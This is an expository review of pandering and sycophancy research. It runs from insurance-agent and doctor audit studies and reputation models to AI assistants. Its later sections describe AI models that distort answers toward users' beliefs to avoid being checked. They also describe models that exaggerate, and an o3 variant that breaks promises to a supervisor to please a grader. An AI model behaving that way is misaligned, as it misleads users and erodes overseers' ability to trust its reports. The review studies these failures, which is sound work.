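Agents had a financial reason to prefer whole life. At one bank that sold insurance, the first-year commission could reach 35% of the premium on whole life and 25% on term. At those rates, the agent would earn about 8,800 rupees from the whole life policy and 700 from the term policy.

Whole life insurance may suit someone who finds it hard to save, because customers lose a lot of money if they stop paying. Anagol and colleagues doubt that this explains its popularity, since other Indian savings products impose similar discipline and offer higher returns, but they still built the argument into their experiment.

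### What customers said and what agents recommended

In the main experiment, auditors made 557 visits to 304 agents. The researchers randomly and independently varied three parts of the script:

- **The need.** Some auditors said they wanted affordable cover in case they died early, which calls for term insurance. Others said they wanted to save as well as protect their families, and lacked the discipline to save on their own.
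- **The belief.** The auditor had heard that either term or whole life insurance might be good for him.
- **The source.** He had heard it from a friend or from another insurance agent.

The auditors didn't know what the researchers were testing. To check that the auditors kept to their scripts, the researchers also sent them to an insurance agent who was secretly in on the study.

When the customer needed term insurance, agents recommended whole life alone in 74% of visits and term alone in 5%. One agent asked a customer who wanted term insurance whether he was planning to kill himself.

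The next table combines visits with either source of the belief. The last column follows from the regression estimates.

| Customer's need | Product he had heard was good | Visits | Agent's recommendation included term | Agent recommended term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable cover | Term | 126 | 25% | 9% |
| Affordable cover | Whole life | 132 | 14% | 2% |
| Help with saving | Term | 154 | 12% | 2% |
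| Help with saving | Whole life | 145 | 2% | 0% |

Hearing that the customer needed affordable cover made agents about 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance, and hearing that he believed in term insurance made them about 10 points more likely. So agents gave a secondhand opinion almost as much weight as the customer's own account of what he needed.

### Following a belief that pays less

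The customers in the third row needed help with saving but had heard good things about term insurance. Whole life was arguably the suitable product for them, and an agent could have earned a larger commission by correcting their belief and selling it. Yet agents included term insurance in their recommendations in 12% of these visits, compared with 2% when the customer had heard good things about whole life.

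This is evidence against the simplest account of bad advice, in which the agent recommends whatever pays him most. It fits an agent who weighs the commission against the chance of a sale and thinks that contradicting a customer might lose the sale. The closest model is Chung and Harbaugh's, in which the advisor cares only about his fee, which can differ between options. In Che and colleagues' basic model, the advisor also wants the better option chosen, and the audits give no sign that these agents did.

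But the agents didn't give up much. They recommended term insurance alone in only three of those 154 visits. Usually they added it to a whole life policy, and the customer's belief made no measurable difference to the total premium they proposed. This is unsurprising given the commissions. For the same cover, whole life paid nearly thirteen times as much in the first year, so an agent would gain by offering term alone only if the customer were about thirteen times as likely to buy it. Adding a cheap policy to an expensive one let the agents agree with the customer and keep most of their commission. The models above don't allow this compromise, because the advisor in them recommends a single option.

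Agents might also have taken the customer's remark as a clue to what he needed. Anagol and colleagues reply that a clue should count for less than an explicit statement of need, and for less still when the two conflict. The first point is persuasive, but the second is weaker because their estimate of how the effect changes when belief and need conflict has a margin of error of about 11 points, as large as the effect.

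### Rival agents and disclosed commissions

A rival agent improves the customer's outside option, which in Che and colleagues' model leads to more pandering. In India, mentioning a rival seemed to reduce pandering for one group, customers who needed term insurance but had heard good things about whole life. Agents included term insurance in their recommendations in 19% of these visits when the customer had heard about whole life from another agent, and in 9% when the source was a friend.

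That isn't a clean test of the theory, because the rival was also the source of the mistaken belief, and the agent could show that he knew more than the rival by contradicting it. The numbers are also small (11 of 57 visits against 7 of 75), and the other three groups showed no comparable change in how often agents included term insurance. When the customer needed term insurance and had heard about it from a rival, agents recommended it alone in about 13% of visits, compared with 5% when a friend had mentioned it. Perhaps they expected him to buy it from the rival otherwise.

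The researchers also studied a legal change that required agents, from July 1, 2010, to disclose their commissions on unit-linked policies, which resemble whole life insurance but invest the savings in shares. Auditors asked about these policies in 257 visits before and after that date. The share of agents who recommended them fell from 83% to 56%, while the share who recommended ordinary whole life rose from 15% to 43%. Hardly any agents recommended term insurance in either period.

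Part of the fall happened because auditors visited more agents of the state-owned insurer after the change, and these agents recommended unit-linked policies less often anyway. After adjusting for this and other differences, the fall was about 19 percentage points. Agents were therefore willing to steer customers away from the product they had asked about once selling it meant revealing the commission. Since the law covered only one product, agents could recommend another that paid well and required no disclosure. A rule covering every policy would have stopped them from avoiding disclosure this way, though the experiment can't show whether their advice would then have improved.

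In a third experiment, with 217 visits, every customer needed term insurance, but some sounded knowledgeable and others sounded confused. Agents recommended term insurance, alone or with another policy, in 27% of visits from the knowledgeable customers and 18% of visits from the others, a marginally significant difference. Most of the difference came from adding term to another policy, as agents were hardly more likely to recommend term alone to the knowledgeable customers.

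### When the client already has a good portfolio

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent auditors with different existing portfolios to financial advisors in the United States. Some auditors had chased returns by buying whatever had recently done well. Others held either a lot of their employer's stock or a well-diversified portfolio of index funds with very low fees.

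Advisors encouraged clients who chased returns, a habit that generates business. But they urged clients with low-fee index funds to move into higher-fee actively managed funds, even though these clients were not making a mistake. Overall, advisors failed to talk clients out of their errors and often reinforced errors that earned the advisors money.

Models of pandering can explain why the advisors argued against index funds. In these models, an advisor chooses among his own options and never recommends that the client do nothing, even if the client would like to hear that. For a client who already owns a sensible portfolio, doing nothing means keeping it. This is the client's outside option, and the advisor earns nothing from it. So an advisor may flatter one client's instincts and attack another's, in both cases to get the client to choose one of his options.

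### Patients who ask for a drug

Doctors are a useful comparison because they often earn nothing extra from the drug they prescribe. In *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein, Feldman and colleagues (2005) sent actors to 152 American doctors, who had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. In 298 visits, the actors described either major depression or adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress for which antidepressants have less clear benefits. The researchers randomly assigned the actor in each visit to ask for Paxil, which the actor claimed to have seen advertised, for medicine in general, or for nothing.

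| Patient's condition | No request | Asked about medicine | Asked about Paxil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 31% | 76% | 53% |
| Adjustment disorder | 10% | 39% | 55% |

The table shows how often doctors prescribed an antidepressant. The first column is the best guide to the doctors' own preferences, because those patients made no request. Chance determined which doctors heard a request, so the differences along each row come from the requests and not from differences in how much doctors like antidepressants. Among patients who asked for Paxil, the diagnosis made almost no difference to how often doctors prescribed an antidepressant.

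Following the patient's lead sometimes corrected undertreatment of depression. When patients with major depression made no request, only 56% of them got the minimum acceptable care, which could be an antidepressant, a referral or an early follow-up visit. When they asked about medication in general, 98% did. But the same readiness to go along with patients also led to doubtful prescriptions for adjustment disorder.

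The study doesn't establish why doctors complied. Some may have pandered because they feared losing the patient or spending ten minutes in an argument. Others may have complied without pandering, because they reasonably thought that a patient who asks for a drug is more willing to take it, or because the request reminded them to consider depression.

### Advisors who believe their own bad advice

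An advisor might give clients what they want because he wants the same thing. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) compared the personal investments of Canadian advisors with those of their clients. The data in a 2017 draft covered 3,276 advisors and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site.

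The advisors typically invested their own money the way they told clients to. They traded often, chased returns and bought expensive, actively managed funds. The average advisor kept only 1.2% of his portfolio in passive funds, slightly less than the average client's 1.5%. After fees, both groups earned about 3% a year less than comparable investments.

Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisors kept investing in expensive portfolios after they left the industry, which suggests they weren't doing it just to show clients that they trusted what they sold. Inertia might explain some of this behavior, but honest error seems the better explanation for most of it. Conflicts of interest still played some part. In an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), the same researchers reported that advisors sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves.

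An advisor's own portfolio has more influence on a client's portfolio than the client's characteristics do, according to the description of Rational Reminder's *Episode 278*, a podcast interview with Linnainmaa. If these advisors were mainly pandering, their recommendations should instead vary with what each client wanted. Some of the resemblance could arise because clients choose advisors who already think as they do. Even so, the Canadian advice seems to reflect the advisors' convictions more than an effort to please clients.

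Shared error could also explain much of the bad advice in India. The official study guide for new agents taught that nothing else could replicate whole life insurance, so many agents may have sincerely believed it was the better product. Anagol and colleagues later surveyed agents and found signs both that their knowledge of the products was limited and that commissions influenced them.

Shared error may explain why agents recommended whole life so often, but it can't easily explain why they recommended term insurance more often to customers who said they had heard good things about it. Chance determined which belief each agent heard, so on average the agents' own opinions were the same in every row of the Indian table.

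Randomly assigning clients' beliefs therefore lets researchers distinguish advisors who follow the client from those who share his mistakes, while an advisor's own portfolio gives some idea of what he believes. To show pandering in the strict sense, researchers would need both kinds of evidence about the same advisor. They could ask agents privately which policy suits a particular customer, then send in that customer some weeks later with a randomly chosen belief. Suppose an agent privately picked term insurance, but recommended whole life to a customer who had heard good things about it and term to one who hadn't. It would be hard to explain those recommendations as a mistake.

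## Agreeing in order to look competent or to avoid being checked

The Indian insurance agents and American doctors may have followed their clients' lead because they feared a refusal, as advisors do in the models of pandering. But people also agree with a boss, an investor or a reader who has nothing to refuse. In a second family of models, the advisor wants others to think he is competent, and what he says depends on how they judge him. Che and colleagues distinguish their model from these because their decision-maker has no doubts about the advisor's ability and the advisor has no future reputation to protect. Wanting to look competent also differs from the concern of Morris's advisor, who feared looking biased.

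### The subordinate who guesses what the boss thinks

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that wants a worker to put effort into estimating something, such as the cost of a new plant, but can evaluate him only by his supervisor's judgment. The supervisor makes her own rough estimate, and the firm pays the worker more the closer his report is to hers.

Judging a worker by how close his estimate is to his supervisor's can work well. Both are estimating the same true cost, so careful research brings his figure closer to hers on average. If he has no idea what she found, his best guess of her estimate is his own honest estimate, so he reports it.

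The problem arises when the advisor gets a hint of what the decision-maker has found. Suppose his research points to $140 million, and he overhears that hers points to $100 million. If both pieces of research are equally good and there is no other information, the best estimate is $120 million. But his bonus is highest if he reports $100 million. If he does, she hears her own figure back and learns nothing from his work.

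The bonus that makes him work also makes him conform. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because its workers then stay honest, and that the urge to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralized. Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute the trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a suitably designed contract can make the worker both exert effort and tell the truth. In the plant example, a simpler remedy is for the supervisor to keep her estimate to herself until she has read his.

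### The manager who watches the share price

*When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) studies a manager who cares about today's share price. Investors have an opinion about what the company should do, but the manager has better information. He makes the decision himself, and investors see his choice before they see how it turns out.

Suppose a company can launch product A or product B, and exactly one would succeed. Investors think A has a 70% chance of success. The manager has research that identifies the right product 80% of the time, whichever one that is. If the research points to A, A's chance of success rises to 90%. If it points to B, B's chance is 63%, so he should launch B.

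If investors believed that the manager followed his research, they would price the company on a 90% chance of success when he launched A and a 63% chance when he launched B. If he wants a high price today, he would therefore launch A even when his research favored B. Investors understand this, so they price the company on a 70% chance when he launches A. He still doesn't switch to B, because investors would infer that his research had favored it and would price the company on a 63% chance. The company ends up with the right product 70% of the time, instead of the 80% it would achieve if he followed his research.

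Product A is the conditionally better-looking option here, as in Che and colleagues' model, but their main remedy, delegation, doesn't help because the manager already has full control over the decision. Che and colleagues also point out that he never panders toward the option with the lower initial expected value, whereas the advisor in their model may.

Brandenburger and Polak show that the market's prejudice can survive even when arbitrarily many informed firms face a similar decision. They also find that concern for the share price wastes more information than herding, in which profit-maximizing firms copy one another. Making the manager wait to sell his shares until the launch had succeeded or failed would help, because he would then follow his research.

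### Why agreement can be evidence of quality

A listener may take agreement as a sign of quality even if she doesn't enjoy it and can't check what she is told. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) showed this for news sources in *Media Bias and Reputation*. In their model, as *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* describes it, a high-quality source reports which of two states is true, while a low-quality source sees only a noisy signal and can report either state.

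Suppose the numbers are the same as in the product launch example, so that out of 100 questions with two possible answers, A is right 70 times and B 30 times. A high-quality source gives A 70 times and B 30 times. A low-quality source has a signal that is right 80% of the time. If it reports honestly, it gives A 62 times (56 correctly and 6 wrongly) and B 38 times (24 correctly and 14 wrongly). It gives B too often because A is right more often, which leaves more chances to answer B by mistake.

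Suppose the reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the source is high-quality. That chance rises to 70/132, or 53%, if the source says A, and falls to 30/68, or 44%, if it says B. She is reasoning correctly when she thinks better of a source that tells her what she already thought likely.

The low-quality source therefore gains by changing some of its Bs to As. It stops when it also says A 70 times in 100, which means changing about one B in five. At that point, either answer leaves its reputation at 50%. Its accuracy drops from 80% to about 78%, because B was the better guess in the cases it changed.

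Feedback can remove this incentive. If the reader later learns the truth, one mistake proves that the source is low-quality, and a source whose signal indicates B is more likely to be right if it reports B. In this example, a source that wants her estimate of its quality to be as high as possible on average reports honestly if the chance that she learns the truth is above about 38%.

### When reputation rewards boldness

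*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that visible outcomes don't generally make experts honest. In the model, an expert sees a signal about something uncertain and makes a report. An evaluator then uses the report and the outcome to judge how good the expert's information was. In the basic version, the expert doesn't know his own ability.

With two possible outcomes, experts can report honestly as long as the prior probability of the likelier outcome is no higher than the average expert's accuracy. If experts are right 80% of the time on average, they can report honestly when one outcome has a 70% chance beforehand. If it has a 90% chance beforehand, it is still 69% likely after a contrary signal, so every expert predicts it and the evaluator learns nothing from their reports.

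When the outcome can be any number, honest reporting is almost never an equilibrium. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster's data indicate 6%. If the data deserve as much weight as the prior, his honest forecast is 4%. An evaluator who trusts him will work out that his data indicated 6%, and will think well of him if growth turns out to be near 6%. But he expects 4%, so he announces 3% to make her think his data indicated 4%. *The strategy of professional forecasting*, by Ottaviani and Sørensen, therefore predicts that if the market expects honesty, forecasts will lean further toward the prior than honest forecasts would.

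A forecaster who knows how good he is can be tempted to exaggerate instead. An able forecaster gives his data more weight, so his forecasts depart further from 2%, which makes a bold forecast evidence of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that such a forecaster wants to exaggerate when signals are normally distributed and the evaluator expects him to report his best estimate.

An expert faces these temptations when the evaluator trusts him. In equilibrium she allows for them, so she isn't misled on average, but the expert can tell her less. He may only be able to say credibly whether his data point above or below 2%. Competition between experts doesn't change this if their errors are independent and each one's payoff depends on how able they all actually are. But when only the best forecast wins a prize, Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2004 working paper on forecasting predicts that forecasters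 will differ too much from one another.

The theory has some laboratory support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that participants who wanted to seem well informed reported truthfully more often when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected the truth. However, some of the participants' behavior did not fit the standard theory.

### An AI company with a reputation to protect

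Cheng and Reshidi apply this kind of reasoning to AI assistants in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. A company advertises how well its model does on, say, graduate mathematics, and a user asks about something else. The company wants her to think the model is equally reliable on her topic, but she doesn't know whether it is, and its answer is one of the few clues she has.

Suppose a homeowner tells an AI assistant that she expects a renovation to cost $50,000, with a standard deviation of about $10,000. The assistant's best estimate combines her prior with its own evidence. The assistant's precision is the weight, between 0 and 1, that its evidence deserves. With a precision of 0.9, its best estimate is 90% of the way from her figure to the one its evidence suggests, and with a precision of 0.5, it is halfway.

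The company advertises a precision of 0.9. If the model really has that precision on renovations, the paper assumes that it reports its best estimate honestly. If its precision there is only 0.5, it turns each best estimate into an answer using a policy that the company fixed before anyone asked a question. The user knows the policy but not which of the two models she is dealing with. After reading the answer, she may check it, which reveals the true cost.

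An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior than the model's best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. If the user's prior is well below the model's best estimate of $60,000, an answer of $57,000 is sycophantic and one of $63,000 is exaggerated.

The company cares only about how likely the user thinks it is, on average, that the model is as good as advertised (measured in log odds). It gets no reward for agreeing with her and no penalty when she checks. Cheng and Reshidi show that the company's loss has three parts.

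- **Answers that look wrong as a group.** Honest answers from the 0.9 model would vary around $50,000 with a standard deviation of about $9,500. Honest answers from the 0.5 model would stay closer to her figure, with a standard deviation of about $7,100. The more the distribution of the weaker model's answers differs from the stronger one's, the more the answers alone give it away.
- **Checks that expose low precision.** The truth typically lies about $7,100 from an honest answer by the 0.5 model, and only about $3,200 from one by the 0.9 model. With these precisions, a check of an honest answer lowers the logarithm of the odds by about 1.2 on average, which is like cutting the odds by 70%.
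- **Checks that expose distortion.** Moving an answer away from the best estimate also moves it, on average, away from the truth. This cost grows with the square of the distance moved, so a shift of $2,000 costs four times as much as a shift of $1,000.

Write T for the distance between the model's best estimate and the user's prior, r(T) for the distance it reports, and α for the probability that she checks the answer. The loss is then

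D(reports, advertised) + D0 · E[α] + E[α · (r(T) − T)²] / (2v).

The first term is the relative entropy between the two distributions of answers, a standard measure of how easy they are to tell apart. D0 is the cost of checking an honest answer, here 1.2, and v is the variance of the truth around an answer from the advertised model.

### Truthful answers are never the company's best policy

Cheng and Reshidi prove that the company can do better than honest reporting, whatever the user's checking habits. If both models were honest, the 0.9 model would give an answer $20,000 from her figure about 4.4 times as often as the 0.5 model, and an answer $30,000 away about 41 times as often. This ratio grows without limit as answers move further from her figure, while the company loses only 1.2 when she checks an honest answer. The company therefore always gains by pushing at least some answers a little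 further out, because a small push makes them look much more like the stronger model's and the company at first loses almost nothing from the added distortion.

If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company exaggerates all of them by the same factor. With no checks, the factor is √(0.9/0.5), or about 1.34, which makes the weaker model's answers vary exactly as much as the stronger one's would. More checking reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. The next table uses the paper's formula.

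| Share of answers that the user checks | Exaggeration | Answer when the best estimate is $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | $63,400 |
| A quarter | 17% | $61,700 |
| Half | 11% | $61,100 |
| All | 7% | $60,700 |

This is the opposite of Gentzkow and Shapiro's result, although in both models a weak source imitates a strong one. A strong source agrees with the prior more often than an honest weak one when the answer is A or B, but strays further from the prior when the answer is an estimate.

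### Checking the surprising answers

Many people probably accept an answer that matches what they expected and check one that doesn't. Every check lowers the weaker model's reputation, even if the model has been honest, so the company has more reason to prefer answers near the user's own view.

Cheng and Reshidi show that if the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, every optimal policy makes some answers sycophantic. Suppose the homeowner never checks an answer that matches her own figure, but checks answers that differ noticeably from it at a steady rate. With precisions of 0.9 and 0.5, checking about one in four of those answers is enough for this result to hold.

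In their numerical example, the model's advertised precision is 0.97 and its actual precision is 0.3. The user almost never checks answers close to her prior, but the rate of checking rises quickly to a quarter as answers move away from it. The model shifts about 85% of its estimates toward her view. It exaggerates the rest, which lie far from her prior, because moving them further out barely raises the chance of a check. If she instead checked a quarter of all answers, however surprising they were, the model would exaggerate every estimate by 19%.

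As the advertised precision approaches 1, sycophancy eventually covers any range of estimates in which more surprising answers are more likely to be checked. A check then reveals even small errors, so avoiding checks matters more than matching the spread of the stronger model's answers. In the limit, the company chooses each answer to minimize the probability of a check times the average squared error the check would reveal.

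Suppose the homeowner checks 20% of the answers that match her figure, and the rate rises by three percentage points for every $1,000 between the answer and her figure. If a model with precision 0.5 estimates $60,000, its answer in this limit is about $58,200, which lowers the chance of a check from 50% to about 45%. If it estimates $55,000, its answer is her own figure, $50,000.

### Which topics should bring out more sycophancy

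The usual explanations of AI sycophancy involve training that rewards agreeable answers. Cheng and Reshidi accept these explanations, but say they weren't designed to account for differences between topics. Their model predicts such differences because an AI's actual precision varies by topic.

At a given advertised precision, sycophancy is rare when the model is either very imprecise or nearly as precise as advertised. If the model knows almost nothing about a topic, its honest answers would all cluster around the user's view and reveal how little it knows, so the company spreads them out. If the model is nearly as good as advertised, checks reveal very little, and the remaining distortion is a slight exaggeration. Advertising higher precision therefore makes sycophancy more common, but making the model worse eventually makes it rarer, even though both widen the gap between advertised and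 actual precision.

Another prediction is that, if the advertised precision is high enough, the model shades its answers more on topics where its remaining uncertainty is larger relative to the variation in its honest answers. That ratio is 1 for a precision of 0.5 and 3 for a precision of 0.25. The comparison assumes that the user checks equally often when answers are equally surprising for their topic.

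The paper cites Çelebi and colleagues (2026), who found that models gave in to a wrong answer from a self-described expert more often on international law than on elementary mathematics, and Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), who found more sycophancy on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. Neither finding tests this theory. If a model is less reliable on law than on arithmetic, it makes sense for it to give a supposed lawyer's view more weight, even if reputation plays no part. And since the theory predicts that sycophancy becomes more frequent and then less frequent as actual precision increases, almost any difference between two topics could fit it unless someone also measures the precision on each topic.

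### How much depends on the assumptions

The commitment assumption is partly realistic for AI assistants, because a company can't weigh each question as it arrives but can shape in training how its model turns evidence into answers. The assumption that users know this policy is less plausible. Few users could say how an assistant distorts its estimates, and the company would have to adjust the distortion for each topic.

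If the user wrongly believes that even the weaker model is honest, the same formulas imply that the company can exaggerate without making her suspicious of bold answers in general. If she checks a quarter of all answers, the exaggeration with precisions of 0.9 and 0.5 rises from 17% to 80%. If she checks fewer than about one in nine, the exaggeration has no limit. The model would also remain sycophantic. With the homeowner's checking habits from the earlier example, it would still shade estimates within about $4,000 of her own figure toward that figure. Her knowledge of the policy therefore affects the size of the two distortions but not their direction.

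The checking rule is a weaker point because Cheng and Reshidi mostly assume it. Their appendix shows that a rational user who only wants an accurate number should do the reverse. If the answers are honest, a surprising one is more likely to come from the better model and so needs less checking. If the homeowner starts out thinking the two models are equally likely, checking an answer $20,000 away from her figure is worth only about half as much to her as checking one that matches it.

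It makes sense for a user to check surprising answers more often if more depends on them. For example, an employee may get the blame for a mistake only when the assistant's answer led her to depart from normal practice. The exact condition, given in the appendix, is that the stakes must grow with surprise faster than the user's remaining uncertainty shrinks. But this assumes honest answers, which are never optimal for the company. A user who knew that the assistant shaded its answers toward her view would have a new reason to check the ones that agreed with her. The paper doesn't work out where checking and reporting would settle if each responded to the other.

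The model that performs as advertised is also assumed to be honest. A company willing to distort a weak model's answers might distort a strong model's too, and then the weak model would have different answers to imitate.

### What would tell the mechanisms apart

These models can all produce agreement, but they differ in what would change it. Some entries in the table follow from a model's logic but aren't stated in its paper.

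| Model | A better outside option | Outcomes become visible later | More checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues: fear of refusal | More pandering, until advice collapses | No change, because the decision is already made | No pandering if she sees the recommended option's value before deciding |
| Prendergast: the boss's opinion sets the pay | No direct effect | Less conformity if the firm pays for accuracy instead | Less conformity if she checks against facts, but not if she checks against her own view |
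| Brandenburger and Polak: today's share price | No direct effect | Honest choices if the manager's reward can wait | Less conformity if investors can see his research |
| Gentzkow and Shapiro: agreement suggests quality | No direct effect | Less conformity, and none if feedback is likely enough | The same as visible outcomes |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen: forecasts and outcomes suggest quality | No direct effect | Already visible, and distortion remains | No further effect |
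| Cheng and Reshidi: avoiding exposure | No direct effect | Slight exaggeration if she compares every answer with the outcome | Less exaggeration if checks are uniform, sycophancy if they target surprises |

The outside option provides the clearest test of pandering because it has no role in the other models. A better alternative for users might make a company care more about its reputation, but that wouldn't change the policy in Cheng and Reshidi's model, where the company already cares only about reputation.

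The theory is harder to test by varying how much checking the assistant expects. If an experimenter told an assistant that the user would verify every answer, and the assistant had adopted Cheng and Reshidi's policy for such users, its answers would move slightly beyond its own best estimates. But in their model the company sets the policy in advance for the checking it expects, so a remark in one conversation may have no effect even if the theory is right. A better test would compare assistants that companies had trained for different groups of users, such as those who routinely check everything and those who check only what surprises them.

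## Why AI assistants lean toward what the user prefers, and how this is measured

The company in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* gains nothing from agreement itself. Real companies often train their assistants on signals that reward agreement, usually without meaning to.

Training from human feedback starts with raters, who see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each answer. The company then adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started with. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the adjustment magnifies that preference.

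Perez and colleagues (2023) detected sycophancy with test questions that language models had written. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* reports that Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that five assistants shifted their answers toward whatever view the user expressed, and attributed this partly to the people who rated answers. According to Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, Sharma and colleagues estimated from about 15,000 comparisons that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%.

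### How a slight taste becomes a strong habit

That seems too small an effect to matter much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how it can grow (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the most common kind of reward model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Ideally, training then makes the assistant give each answer y with a probability proportional to

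(base model's probability of y) · e^(β · score of y),

where β measures how hard the company optimizes.

Suppose a programmer wrongly blames a bug on the database, and in 60% of comparisons raters prefer an answer that agrees with her to one that corrects her. Those odds are 1.5 to 1, so each unit of β multiplies the odds that the assistant agrees by 1.5. The table shows how often the assistant agrees with her.

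| Optimization strength β | Base model agrees 30% of the time | Base model agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 49% | 2% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% |

A base model that almost never makes the programmer's mistake is fairly unlikely to end up agreeing with it unless the company optimizes very hard, but a base model that is unsure can end up agreeing nearly every time, even though two in five raters preferred the correction.

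Raters can also prefer agreement in most comparisons even when its average score is no higher than the correction's. Suppose the base model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Nine are plausible, and each beats the correction 60% of the time. The tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average score is slightly below the correction's, so very light optimization makes agreement rarer. At β = 1, however, the formula shows agreement rising from 30% to 37%. Training has nearly eliminated the absurd version and made the plausible ones more common, so the remaining sycophancy is harder to spot.

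Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. An assistant can therefore become more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

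Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The first bias favors whichever view the user has stated, so balancing the training data between, say, left-wing and right-wing questions wouldn't remove it.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop the amplification, a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the database example, a penalty equal to the score gap, about 0.41, would hold agreement at 30%. The company would need a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which is hard when an assistant agrees through framing or omission. The researchers haven't trained a model this way.

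### When users or automatic graders do the judging

Companies also train models on users' reactions. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and attributed the update's sycophancy partly to too much weight on short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on user feedback learn to game it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* cites both. A thumbs-up usually comes before the user knows whether the advice worked, so it can reward an answer that merely sounded right.

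For coding and similar tasks, an automatic grader often replaces the human judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of what their developers want. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

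A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied.

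This behavior is closer to pandering than anything in the rater experiments, because it depends on what the model has learned about its judge. But the judge here is the grader, and the model may please it at the user's expense. Højmark and colleagues also think the same model could follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. So their results don't show that a chatbot agrees with its users for strategic reasons.

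### Checking the conditions for pandering

Suppose a coding assistant proposes changes to a program. The programmer can accept a change or write her own, and the company judges the assistant by how often she accepts.

Training then rewards acceptance, which the pandering model requires. Comparisons by raters don't create the same incentive, because the rater always picks one of the two answers and can't reject both. If training rewards only acceptance, the assistant resembles Chung and Harbaugh's consultants, who earned a fee when the client followed their advice. To resemble the department in Che and colleagues' model, the assistant would also have to gain more when the programmer accepts a better change. The company could do this by rewarding changes that pass tests or that nobody has to undo a month later.

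Whether the assistant undervalues the outside option depends on what the company counts. Suppose the assistant has ten good suggestions, each with an 80% chance of acceptance, and ten doubtful ones, each with a 30% chance. If it shows all twenty, the programmer accepts 11 on average, or 55%. If it shows only the good ones, she accepts 8, or 80%. A company that counts accepted changes therefore encourages the assistant to make suggestions even where she should leave the code alone, while one that tracks the acceptance rate encourages it to withhold doubtful suggestions. A shopping assistant that earns a commission fits the model better, because it gets nothing if the customer buys nothing.

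The pandering model also requires an advisor who knows that another option is better, such as a department that recommends one candidate while believing another is better. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions that each model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. The models often switched to a wrong answer after the user endorsed it. They had the right answer available beforehand, but the user's remark may have changed their assessment as well as their reply, in which case they would not fit the pandering model.

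The decision-maker in the pandering model knows how the advisor slants his advice, but real users know this only roughly. The results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* are consistent with users allowing for sycophancy on average, and with infrequent users allowing for it less. A programmer who works with the same assistant every day can learn which of its suggestions tend to fail, but someone who asks a shopping assistant about a washing machine once in ten years can't.

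### A trained habit is not a strategy

If an assistant agreed with users to win their approval, it should agree less when they can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The answers shifted toward the user's false belief about equally in both cases.

This counts against pandering, though not decisively. In both cases, the researchers told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, so a model that followed instructions had nothing to gain from pleasing the user. The models deferred to the user anyway, which looks more like habit than calculation. A fairer test of pandering would openly reward the model in one condition when the user accepts its answer, and in another make it impossible for the user to refuse.

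A habit learned in training can still resemble a strategy if it fits users' past responses closely enough. For example, if experienced programmers in the training data dismiss more suggestions, the assistant may learn to tilt its advice further toward what the user prefers when a prompt shows that the user is experienced. But the habit is fitted to past users, and present users may respond differently.

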